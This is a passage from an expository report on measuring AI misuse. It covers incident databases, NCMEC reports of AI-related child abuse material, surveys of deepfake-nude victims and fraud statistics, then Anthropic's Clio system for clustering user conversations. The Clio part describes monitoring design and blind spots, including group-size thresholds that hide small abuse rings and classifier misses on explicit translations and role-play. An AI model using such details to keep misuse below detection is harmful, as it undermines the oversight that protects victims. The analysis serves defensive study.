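Researchers can rarely check how well news reports track a harm, because nobody has the true count. Self-driving car collisions in California are an exception, because every company testing the cars on public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. They say the two sources overlap for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months.

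The database had at most four incidents in a month, and the DMV had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation. The square of the correlation shows that the news-based count explains about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions. Slow reporting doesn't account for the weak correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised it to 0.199 at most, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

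They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

Much of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were classed as "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that no month in the DMV series fell into. The two sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, which is better than the headline figure suggests but still poor.

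The third comparison used an algorithm to find change points, dates at which the typical level of a series shifts. It found five in the DMV series and three in the database, but only those in February 2021 and November 2024 matched. News reports therefore missed three of the five DMV shifts and showed one, in October 2022, that was absent from the collision reports.

One of the missed shifts probably reflects the end of Cruise's robotaxi service. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet. The company suspended operations, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the same period the risk score based on the database rose because the press was covering the accident, although the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

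The test was somewhat unfair because the database's 75 self-driving incidents, which go back to 2014, include some from outside California and a complaint about how Tesla described its driver-assistance software, which could never appear in a collision report. The sample is also small. If the database had recorded a random tenth of all collisions, and collisions averaged nine a month with a standard deviation of five, the expected correlation would be a little under 0.5, because a sample of about one case a month is very noisy. The observed correlation of 0.123 is well below that, so the small sample is probably only part of the explanation.

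The database probably records a smaller share of cases for most kinds of misuse than for self-driving car crashes. A crash happens in public, the car belongs to a known company, and someone has to repair the damage, whereas fraudsters hide and their victims may too. Deepfake incidents are more numerous in the database than self-driving ones, at about 6.5 a month since March 2022, so random noise distorts their trend less. But the trend may still be inaccurate, and no authority collects mandatory reports of deepfakes to check it against. The California result is a good reason not to treat monthly changes in a misuse count as changes in misuse, but it can't be used to correct the counts for fraud or fake nudes.

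### Attention and delay

Abraham and colleagues tried to estimate how much public attention inflates the count of deepfake incidents. After adjusting for time and the spread of deepfake tools, they found that a rise of one standard deviation in Google searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88% more recorded incidents. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.121), so the true effect could be zero. Incidents can also drive searches, as happened when fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024. A model that treats all such attention as distortion will therefore remove some real harm from the count.

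To allow for late reports about self-driving cars, the researchers corrected the last six months of counts for cases still to come. Deepfake incidents enter the database faster. Since 2021, half have been added within about a day and 97.7% within four months. Even so, the correction for the latest month could multiply the count by as much as five, which would make the result depend more on the correction than on the recorded incidents. Leaving the last four months out of a deepfake trend is safer.

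Older dates are also unreliable. Allmendinger and colleagues could determine when the harm began for 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents they studied most closely. For the other 865, they had to use the date listed in the database. Their results were the same with either kind of date, but a maintainer looking for the month a new method appeared might instead find the month a newspaper first reported it.

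### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI incidents involving children, shows how much the findings depend on how incidents are labelled. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers read each incident and assigned it a type of harm to the child and one main cause.

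Sexualisation, which includes fake nudes, was the most common type of harm, with 316 incidents. Sexual exploitation, such as distributing or selling such images, added 131, so the two make up a third of the collection. But the researchers classed only 297 of the 1,331 incidents as misuse or abuse. They attributed 779 to how people and organisations deployed and governed the systems, 196 to faults in the technology and 59 to data handling.

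Of the 447 incidents of sexualisation and exploitation, 100 had "malicious use" as their main cause. Another 138 had "violation of contextual norms", which covers systems used where people expect more protection for children, and 78 had failure to comply with rules. Someone maintaining a misuse threat model who searched the data only for malicious use would miss more than three quarters of these incidents, including some in which a person clearly meant harm and a company had also failed to prevent it.

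The coders often disagreed about causes. Their agreement score was 0.67 for causes and 0.73 for harms, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions. They found it especially hard to distinguish improper use from malicious use. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat the findings about causes as provisional.

The researchers also acknowledge that every incident reached them through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and that none includes a child's own account. The sources are mostly in English, and the researchers did not record countries. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce an event that a newspaper can report. The number of incidents rose sharply after 2022, but the study has no figure for how many children used these systems, so it cannot show whether the risk to each child increased.

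### What companies tell investors

Company disclosures seem to do little to fill these gaps. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that investors would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved told investors before and after each one. In 950 cases, about half, the company mentioned that kind of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. In 845 cases it mentioned the risk both times, and in 99 only afterwards. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, under 2%.

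Among misuse incidents, companies never mentioned the relevant risk in 42% of those involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and in 62 of the 64 involving disinformation and surveillance. In most of the fraud, scam and manipulation incidents, someone outside the company had misused its system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and the people who were deceived bore most of the loss.

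This comparison favors the companies because it gives them credit for naming the general kind of risk. It also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. The incidents come from the same three databases, so this study also misses harms that never reached the news.

The proportion of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. After the release of ChatGPT, many companies added general warnings about AI to their filings, and those warnings now match more incidents, so the fall is not evidence that companies became more open about their incidents. For the same reason, a count of warnings about AI fraud would rise steeply whether or not fraud had increased.

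### What the databases do well

The databases are much better at showing how misuse happens than how often. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, then shared the fakes in messaging groups. This one record identifies the attacker, victim, tool and route for a threat model. It also shows that a reporting button inside the app would be of little use, because the girls had never used the app.

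Reading the records also helped with the self-driving cars. Using only the AI Incident Database and their general knowledge of the industry, Abraham and colleagues identified the first Waymo incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit after October 2023. The algorithm had missed Cruise's exit. This wasn't a blind test, since people who follow self-driving cars already know what happened to Cruise, but someone maintaining a threat model will usually have background knowledge too.

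A single well-documented case can also justify adding an entry to a threat model. When Jiao and colleagues tested categories designed for harms to adults, some cases did not fit, so they added types such as sexual exploitation and compulsive use. Analysts don't need to count incidents to see that a threat model lacks an entry for students who use nudify apps on classmates.

The databases can also supply a minimum. If a database contains 40 separate, well-supported cases of a fraud, there were at least 40. Mengesha and colleagues use incident counts this way, as a lower bound for an estimate built from other data. The minimum is valid only after someone has removed duplicates and checked that each record describes the right kind of harm. It will also rise as more cases come to light, even if the harm itself is falling.

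### NCMEC and Amazon

US companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC, so counting these cases doesn't depend on a victim willing to come forward or an interested journalist. But the reports don't always make clear what role AI played. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form had one box labelled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for newly generated images, text requests, real abuse images that users had uploaded to an AI tool, and old images in training data.

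In July 2025 the New York Times reported that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had made 380,000 of those reports, which Bloomberg traced six months later to the company's scans of its training data. By then the press release for a US Senate bill had repeated the claim that AI-generated material was multiplying.

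Many of the files may not have shown abuse. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set its scanning software to flag too much, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes a statement in which the company called this approach cautious and said its scans could not provide as much detail as tools that monitor customers. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports had included neither the file nor its hash (a digital fingerprint that identifies a known image).

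The full figures for 2025 are in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. All are rounded, and most are minimums:

| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no information anyone could act on | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and typing prompts to try to generate such material | 30,000 |
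| Users altering or otherwise processing an abuse file with AI, "without text prompts included" | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| A link to AI that the report did not explain | 133,000 |

Amazon accounts for about three quarters of the increase since 2024. The other rows of the table add up to about 330,000 reports, five times the 67,000 in 2024. The sixfold rise mentioned earlier came from subtracting one rounded total from another.

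Even this comparison excludes Amazon's reports from only one of the two years. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn, who doesn't say how many had the AI box ticked. If none did, everyone else's reports rose fivefold. If all did, everyone else's reports rose ninefold, from about 36,000 to 330,000. A maintainer should record a five- to ninefold increase and label it as growth in reports.

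The number of reports Amazon made was alone a warning sign. In 2024, Amazon and its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports of every kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the 2025 volume "really an outlier". Checking each large reporter's count separately would have exposed the problem in July 2025, because the New York Times had published Amazon's share by then.

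The correction then went a little too far. McNulty told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon had come in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn concluded that there was never a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. Her conclusion fits the 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing it. But even without Amazon, the first half of 2025 had about 105,000 AI-related reports, more than the whole of 2024. For all of 2025, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing AI-made abuse material, generating it or trying to. Most of these are the 145,000 in the fifth row of the table. NCMEC's wording doesn't make clear whether the users in those 145,000 reports typed no prompt or whether the companies left the prompts out, so it's unclear whether a filter on text prompts could have stopped them.

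Even without Amazon's reports, the total depends heavily on one company, OpenAI, which made about 75,000 of the remaining 105,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Across all kinds of child exploitation, five companies made more than 75% of that year's reports to NCMEC. A change in one company's scanning software can therefore raise or lower the national figure. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports had already improved in early 2026, so the AI-related total for that year could fall by hundreds of thousands even if offenders' behavior doesn't change.

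A new law can increase the number of reports, just as a new scanner can. After a law required US companies to report child sex trafficking, their reports of it to NCMEC rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC describes the increase as a more realistic view of a crime that was already there.

The companies left most AI-generated files unlabeled. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in reports had marked just over 11,000 files that way. The companies also attached the AI label to hundreds of thousands of reports with no AI-generated material in them.

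NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025. About 170,000 came from members of the public, and around 5,700 of those came directly from victims.

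## Surveying victims whom the reports miss

Victim surveys avoid most of the gaps in incident databases, because people can answer without having gone to the police or talked to a journalist. But surveys still miss victims who don't know what was done to them, such as a woman who is unaware that a sexual deepfake of her exists.

Official reports can miss nearly all cases of abuse. UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) draws on surveys of about 21,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in 21 countries, and covers every kind of sexual abuse that involves digital technology. Children reported fewer than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about more than 40%.

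### How answers become a rate

For Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 filled in an 18-minute online questionnaire in September and October 2024. Thorn is a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. The sample did not match the country exactly, partly because the researchers had deliberately recruited extra people of colour, so they weighted the answers by age, gender, race and region:

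$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ answers yes and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is larger for people from groups that the sample underrepresents. Suppose that 700 girls and 300 boys answer, and that 8% of the girls and 4% of the boys say yes. The raw rate is 6.8%. If the population is half girls and half boys, the weighted rate is 6%.

Weighting can't correct for people who are missing from a survey for reasons connected with the harm. Thorn recruited everyone under 18 through a parent or other caregiver, who had to consent. If the parents of victims refused more often than other parents, the survey's rate of victimization is too low, and weighting by age or region won't fix that.

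What a yes means depends on how the question is worded. Thorn asked respondents whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes" of them, and 6% said yes. "Technology" covers more than AI, and some of the respondents who admitted making such images named Photoshop. Only 41% of the sample had heard the term "deepfake nudes", so the questionnaire had to explain it.

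The word "ever" makes this a lifetime rate, which can stay high for years after the abuse slows because past victims will always answer yes. Questions about the past year are better for detecting change, although people tend to misdate memorable events and may include something that happened eighteen months ago. Thorn's 6% is therefore not directly comparable to a one-year figure from another survey.

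### "It happened to me" and "I know someone"

Many surveys ask whether respondents have heard of a case, rather than whether they were victims. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024) found that 15% of 1,316 US high-school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school in the previous school year. This question is easier to answer honestly, and it can reveal cases that the victims would not mention. But hundreds of students can answer yes because of one image. If 400 students in a school of 1,000 hear about a fake nude of one girl, 40% have heard of a case and 0.1% are victims.

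The organisation's own press release, *CDT Research Reveals Widespread Tech-Powered Sexual Harassment in K-12 Public Schools*, dropped this distinction, saying that about 2.3 million students "have experience with" sexual deepfakes at their school. That is roughly 15% of the 15 million students in US public high schools. Indicator's *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*, an online library of research on digital deception, converted the same 15% into as many as 225,000 deepfake nudes. This looks like a slip by a factor of ten, but even the corrected figure would be the number of students who have heard of an image, not the number of images.

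Internet Matters, a British non-profit with industry funding, combined even more kinds of experience in one figure. Indicator reports that at least 13% of the British teenagers in the non-profit's 2024 survey had made a deepfake nude, knew someone who had, or had come across one. The 13% includes offenders, their friends and teenagers who saw one such image online, without distinguishing between them, and it may leave out some victims.

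UNICEF surveyed children in 11 countries, and in some of them up to 1 in 25 said that someone had turned their picture into a sexual deepfake in the past year (*‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’*, 2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What a yes means | Period | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | Americans aged 13 to 20 | Someone made a deepfake nude of me | Ever | 6% |
| Thorn | The same people | I personally know someone who had this happen before 18 | Ever | 10% |
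| Center for Democracy & Technology | US high-school students | I heard of a case involving someone at my school | School year 2023–24 | 15% |
| Internet Matters | British teenagers | I made one, know someone who did, or came across one | Not limited to a year | 13% |
| UNICEF | Internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries | Someone made one of me | Past year | Up to 4% |

Only the first and last rows are rates of victimisation. A maintainer can use the other rows to decide whether schools need a procedure, but not to fill in a threat model's frequency entry.

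Thorn's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If 6% of young people were victims, and each respondent knew 20 others well enough to hear about it, about 71% would know at least one victim ($1 - 0.94^{20}$), but only 10% did. Victims may keep quiet, and only 23% of them said they had told friends they knew offline. Cases may also cluster in a few schools, or some of the 6% may not be real victims. The survey can't separate these explanations, so the mismatch is a reason to treat 6% as a rough figure.

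### Who appears on public sites

A count of public material gives a different view of the victims. MrDeepFakes was the largest open site for sexual deepfakes until it shut down in May 2025. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* found 43,000 videos there in late 2023. Over 90% of them named the person they depicted, for a total of 3,803 people. The ten people who appeared most often were in 400 to 900 videos each, while over 40% of the people named were in only one.

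The researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often. Of these, 95.3% were women, and most were actors, musicians, television personalities or influencers. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, such as people with at least 100,000 Instagram followers. Yet 271 of the 1,942, or 14%, fell far below the thresholds, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of those. Two users had posted over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters with little or no following. Some of the 271 may have deleted their accounts after finding the videos, which would make them look less famous than they had been.

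Nobody checked the other 1,861 people, who make up 49% of the identified victims but appear in under 5% of the videos. The share of non-celebrities among them is probably higher than 14%. Counting people therefore leads to a different safeguard than counting videos does. Someone who counts videos will conclude that the site was about famous actresses and propose a list of famous faces.

Later studies of sites where people share image generators also found that deepfake models and requests were mostly of women. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined over 2,000 downloadable models, each imitating a particular person, and 96% of them imitated women, some with small followings. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) covers requests on Civitai, a site where users offer rewards for images or models they want. The 323 requests for deepfakes included 289 of women and 31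 of men. All but 24 were for material that was not sexually explicit, so the requests are better evidence of whose likeness people wanted than of whom they meant to abuse.

Like the 2019 and 2023 counts, these percentages don't form a trend, because 95% is a share of videos' subjects, 96% of models and 89% of requests.

### What boys report

Surveys of young people don't show the same lopsided ratio. In Thorn's sample, 7% of men and boys and 7% of women and girls said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The rate was 10% for boys and 4% for girls among 13- and 14-year-olds, and 6% for men and 10% for women among 18- to 20-year-olds.

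The figures for the youngest group come from 146 boys and 130 girls, so about 15 boys and 5 girls said yes. The usual margin of error for a share $p$ among $n$ people is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is 1.3 percentage points for the 6% in the whole sample and nearly 5 for the boys. A version of the formula better suited to small numbers gives ranges of 6% to 16% for the boys and 2% to 9% for the girls. These ranges overlap, and they allow only for chance in a random sample, which an online panel isn't. If nine of the 15 boys had been joking or had misread the question, the boys' and girls' rates would be the same. Thorn asks for more research on this result.

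The real difference could still be large. Fake nudes of boys may stay in group chats, where researchers who count public videos won't see them. UNICEF's researchers found that abusers exploit people's tendency to play down the abuse of boys and the expectation that boys should cope alone. Boys may therefore also be less likely to report abuse. Evidence from boys in their own words is scarce. UNICEF's interviews with survivors included 90 women and girls and 10 men and boys.

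The answer also depends on who is asked. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the 202 students who had heard of a sexual deepfake whether they had heard of more cases involving girls or boys. Overall, 51% said girls, 14% said boys and 26% said both equally, but 70% of female students said girls, compared with 37% of male students. Teachers were closer to an even split, with 37% saying girls and 25% saying boys. Of the 24 people who told Thorn they had made such images, 74% had made them of females and 25% of males, although 24 people are too few to support a conclusion.

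This evidence is enough to add schoolboys to a threat model as victims, with the frequency marked as unknown, but not to say that boys are now targeted as often as girls. An easy next step is to test the existing detector on images of boys, which doesn't require knowing how many boys are victims.

### New surveys and old totals

A repeated survey can show whether a harm is growing only if the question stays the same. In Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 34% of teenagers reported an "online sexual interaction" under the established definition, which covers things like sexual messages and requests for nudes. Adding deepfake nudes, sexual extortion and the sharing of nudes to the definition raised the figure to 45%. Under the old definition, these experiences had become less frequent than in earlier years, so comparing the new total with an old one would have made a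 decrease look like an increase.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in hand* repeated the school survey in summer 2025. The share of students who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school fell from 15% to 12%, while the share of parents who had heard of one rose from 7% to 10%. Parents probably hear about such cases later than students do, and from the news and the school as well as from their children, so the rise among parents seems to reflect growing awareness. The fall among students is only just larger than sampling error would explain. It means that not every survey shows the problem growing, but it doesn't prove that the problem has shrunk.

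UNICEF's totals need a similar check. In February 2026, it estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims of sexual deepfakes. In September, it put the number at over 1.1 million in nine countries. The second figure is not evidence of a decline because it covers two fewer countries.

The 1.2 million children who "disclosed" it, according to the February statement, are an estimate based on interviews with about 1,000 children in each country. Analysts multiplied each national rate by the number of children in the country and the share of them who are online. If the highest rate was 1 in 25, at most about 440 of the 11,000 children interviewed said yes. That is still far more than the 82 victims in Thorn's survey, and the household samples covered nearly all of each country. But in a country with 5 million children online, each yes adds about 5,000 to the total.

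### Other faults in the surveys

The wording of some survey questions makes one answer more likely. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked students whether they agreed that sharing a sexual deepfake is as damaging as sharing a real intimate image, and 83% agreed. It let teachers and parents choose which was worse, and 63% of teachers and 72% of parents called the two equally harmful. Students may think differently from adults, but people also tend to agree with statements they are given. The organisation's 2025 definition describes deepfakes as "incredibly realistic", so a student who has seen a clumsy fake might reasonably answer no when asked about deepfakes.

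Thorn prefaced each sensitive question with a note that the respondent was never to blame. The note probably brings out some true answers that a questionnaire without it would miss. It also signals what kind of answer the researchers expect, and nobody has measured how these two effects compare.

People's predictions of their own behavior are a poor guide to what victims did. In Thorn's survey, 53% of respondents who had not been victims said they would report the perpetrator to the police, but 21% of the 82 victims said they had. A team scaling up police reports to account for unreported cases would multiply them by about two using the first figure and by about five using the second. With so few victims surveyed, the second multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from three to eight.

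The sponsors also have interests. Campaigning organisations need public attention, and a non-profit that takes industry money has a reason not to blame the industry. Their surveys are still usable, since Thorn publishes its questions, dates and the size of every subgroup, so readers can see that the 10% figure for young boys is based on about 15 people.

Most countries have no survey. UNICEF's newer round covered Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) reports that the older round covered 12 countries in Africa and South-East Asia, mostly in 2020 and 2021. The September report gives no figure for AI-made images in those 12 countries. Nobody has published an estimate for Kenya or Indonesia, for example, so a threat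 model for a worldwide product should leave their rates blank instead of copying in the American one.

### Grok and the delay before publication

Surveys are also slow. Thorn's latest interviews ended on 1 December 2025 and the results came out on 28 July 2026, almost eight months later.

A month after those interviews, in January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. A user could reply to somebody's photograph with a request, and the altered picture would appear in the same public conversation, so users didn't need a separate nudify app or a forum like MrDeepFakes. This changed the tool and the route in the threat model and greatly increased exposure, because anyone with a photograph on X could become a target.

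UNICEF warned on 4 February that the risks grow when companies build image generators into social media, where altered pictures spread quickly. But none of the surveys above can show who Grok's victims were, because all the interviews took place before January. Thorn's first results that could include them will appear in mid-2027 if it keeps to its timetable. A maintainer who waited for a survey before adding this new route would leave the threat model out of date for a year and a half.

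The surveys' delay matters less for entries that change slowly. Attackers' routes can change a lot in two years, but the finding that few victims go to the police will probably still hold.

### Shares, counts and growth

Suppose a reliable survey does become available and shows the mix of victims changing. In this invented example, a sexual deepfake tool has 1,000 victims in the first year, and 99% are women. Three years later it has 20,000 victims, and 90% are women.

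| | First year | Three years later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 990 | 18,000 | 18-fold |
| Men | 10 | 2,000 | 200-fold |
| Women's share | 99% | 90% | |

A team that looks only at the share will see that nine in ten victims are still women and leave its safeguards alone. Suppose the engineers trained its detector almost entirely on pictures of women, and it misses 10% of the images of women and 60% of the images of men. In the first year it missed 99 women and 6 men. Now it misses 1,800 women and 1,200 men, so men are a tenth of the victims but 40% of those the detector misses. The overall false negative rate has risen only from 10.5% to 15%, which the team might not find alarming. If the only help on offer is a referral to a women's charity, there may also be 2,000 men who can't get help.

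A team that looks only at growth makes the opposite mistake. Men's cases grew 200-fold and women's 18-fold, so the team might divide its 20 reviewers in that proportion, 18 for men and 2 for women. Each reviewer would then have 111 cases if assigned to men and 9,000 if assigned to women, even though women account for 17,010 of the 19,000 additional victims. The men's growth rate is also unreliable because it starts from only ten cases. If the first survey had missed another ten men, the true growth would be 100-fold, whereas missing ten women would barely change the women's rate.

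The team should use the count to decide how many reviewers each group gets, and the detector's error rate within each group to decide what the engineers fix first. In this example, retraining on pictures of men would help a great deal with little downside for anyone, and most of the reviewers would keep working on women's cases. Growth is useful mainly for alerting the team to a group it had been ignoring.

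### Fraud victims by age

Many people picture the victim of a voice-clone fraud as a grandparent, like the victim in the invented threat model at the start. This belief combines two claims, that older people are victims more often and that they lose more.

Official figures on fraud in general support only the second. In the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint data up to 2024, complainants in their twenties were more likely to have lost money than those in their seventies, but the median loss was higher among the older group and highest among people over 80. Like all reports, complaints can mislead, because the young and the old may differ in what they bother to report. The Crime Survey for England and Wales avoids this problem by asking a sample of households about fraud, whether or not they told the police. In its results up to 2024, people aged 75 and over were less likely to have been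 victims than middle-aged people.

Both sources have gaps that affect what they show about victims' ages. The household survey leaves out care homes, where some of the most vulnerable old people live. It also covers only crimes against the respondent, so a payroll clerk who sends her employer's money to a caller imitating her director's voice has no loss of her own to mention. Employees deceived in this way are mostly of working age.

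Neither source settles the question for AI-assisted fraud, because both count fraud of every kind, and a victim often can't tell whether the caller used AI. A survey could come closer to an answer by asking what victims did notice, such as whether the caller sounded like someone they knew, and whether they checked with that person afterwards. It would also have to include people who received such a call and lost nothing, because the risk for each age group depends on how many people fraudsters call, how many of those pay, and how much they pay.

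Suppose, using invented numbers, that fraudsters call 100 of every 1,000 people under 35 and 60 of every 1,000 people over 70, and that one in ten of those called pays in both groups. The younger group has 10 victims and the older group has 6. If each younger victim loses $500 and each older victim loses $3,000, the younger group loses $5,000 in total and the older group $18,000. A bank trying to prevent the most losses would put its payment delays on older customers' accounts first. A company deciding whom to warn about cloned voices would have to include the young, who in this example get more of the calls and make up most of the victims.

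## Finding new misuse in a provider's own usage data

An AI provider can see from its logs what people asked for the same day, without waiting eight months for survey results. This includes requests from attackers whose victims will never find out. The provider can also count the conversations on its own service, which gives it the exposure figure that incident databases lack.

Providers handle too many conversations for people to read, often millions a day, so they use software to check them. A classifier checks each conversation for a harm that somebody has already defined, such as a request for a fraud script. It can count that harm from week to week, but it will miss one that nobody thought to define. Clustering doesn't require harms to be defined in advance. A program groups similar conversations and describes each group, and a person reads the descriptions for anything unexpected. At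 the voice-cloning company, a classifier would count scripts about arrested grandchildren, while clustering might turn up a group of scripts aimed at payroll clerks before anyone had added payroll clerks to the threat model.

### How Clio worked

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most detailed account of such a system in December 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes each step and includes most of the prompts. The models used in the paper are now two years old, but Anthropic still uses the method under another name.

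Clio started with a random sample of conversations and extracted several attributes from each one. Ordinary code could compute simple attributes, such as the number of messages. For less obvious ones, such as what the user wanted overall, a small model read the conversation and wrote an answer of at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details.

Another program turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar numbers. K-means, a standard algorithm, then sorted the conversations into a chosen number of groups by similarity. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret because attackers could use it to work out how many similar requests they can make before those requests form a visible group.

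A larger model then wrote a title and a two-sentence description for each group. It used 50 summaries from inside the group and the 50 most similar ones from outside to help describe what set the group apart. Since a big run produces thousands of groups, the model also arranged them into broader categories. Staff could browse these as a tree or a map, and colour the map by language, growth or the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged.

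Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 to process the conversations with the small model. To test accuracy, they generated 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages on topics from 20 known categories. Clio matched 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

On a second set of 19,488 synthetic chats about topics such as drug manufacturing and extremism, Clio's accuracy was 84%. This result is quoted less often than the first but matters more for misuse. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy partly to overlapping categories and partly to the model's tendency to avoid writing such chats, which made the test data worse. Both tests also gave Clio the list of categories to sort into. When Clio generated its own categories, the researchers could only judge whether the results looked sensible, so neither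 percentage measures how often Clio finds a kind of misuse that nobody has named.

### Privacy against detail

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it drops every group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes group descriptions that contain private information. In a check of 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

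Anthropic switches off both protections for safety work. The minimum group sizes are meant to hide small groups of people, which are often what investigators need to find. If a fraud ring used 12 accounts to request 600 romance-scam messages, a rule that drops groups with fewer than 50 accounts would remove the ring from the results. Investigators also have to trace a group back to its accounts before they can ban anyone. To compensate, Anthropic restricts these results to a few authorised staff and doesn't automatically ban accounts for appearing in a suspicious group.

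Clio's most useful finds were networks of accounts. In one network, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, which is prohibited. Accounts in a second network used an identical, elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and those in a third were reselling access to Claude. A simple search for matching text would have missed several of these networks because of the formats they used.

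Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises, such as after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer. Before that year's US elections, a model picked out conversations with any link to US politics, and Clio grouped them. Staff had worried about disinformation campaigns and impersonation of election officials, but most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules also prohibit. The removals are useful evidence of what users commonly do, but weaker evidence that covert campaigns were rare, because people running them have more reason to disguise their requests.

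### Using groups to audit a classifier

Clustering can also show where existing classifiers make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 and had a model score each one from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning). For each cluster, they compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so differences in concern score accounted for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

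They then inspected the groups where the two measures disagreed. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes, and 60% in a group asking for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés contain many personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They also wrongly flagged some programming questions about security and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures.

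A flag rate of 31% doesn't mean that the false negative rate was 69%, since some of the role-play may have been within the rules. To find the real rate, people have to read some of the conversations. Suppose the group contains 10,000 conversations, of which the classifiers flag 3,100, and reviewers read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. If 90 of the flagged conversations and 40 of the unflagged ones break the rules, the classifiers caught about 2,790 violations and missed about 2,760:

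$$\text{false negative rate} \approx \frac{0.40 \times 6{,}900}{0.40 \times 6{,}900 + 0.90 \times 3{,}100} \approx 50\%$$

Even these misses are not necessarily successful attacks, because the chatbot may have refused the request.

The audit skipped the human reading and treated the model's concern score as the truth. In a separate check, people rated 200 conversations, and their ranking agreed well with the model's (a correlation of 0.84). But half of those conversations had already been flagged by Anthropic's safety tools, so the check provides little evidence about harmful conversations that the tools miss, which the audit is meant to find. If fraudsters adopt a new code word that neither the model nor the classifiers recognise, both measures will wrongly indicate that the group is harmless. A maintainer should therefore also have people read a few unflagged conversations from groups where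 the measures agree before passing the errors on to whoever retrains the detector.

### What providers publish now

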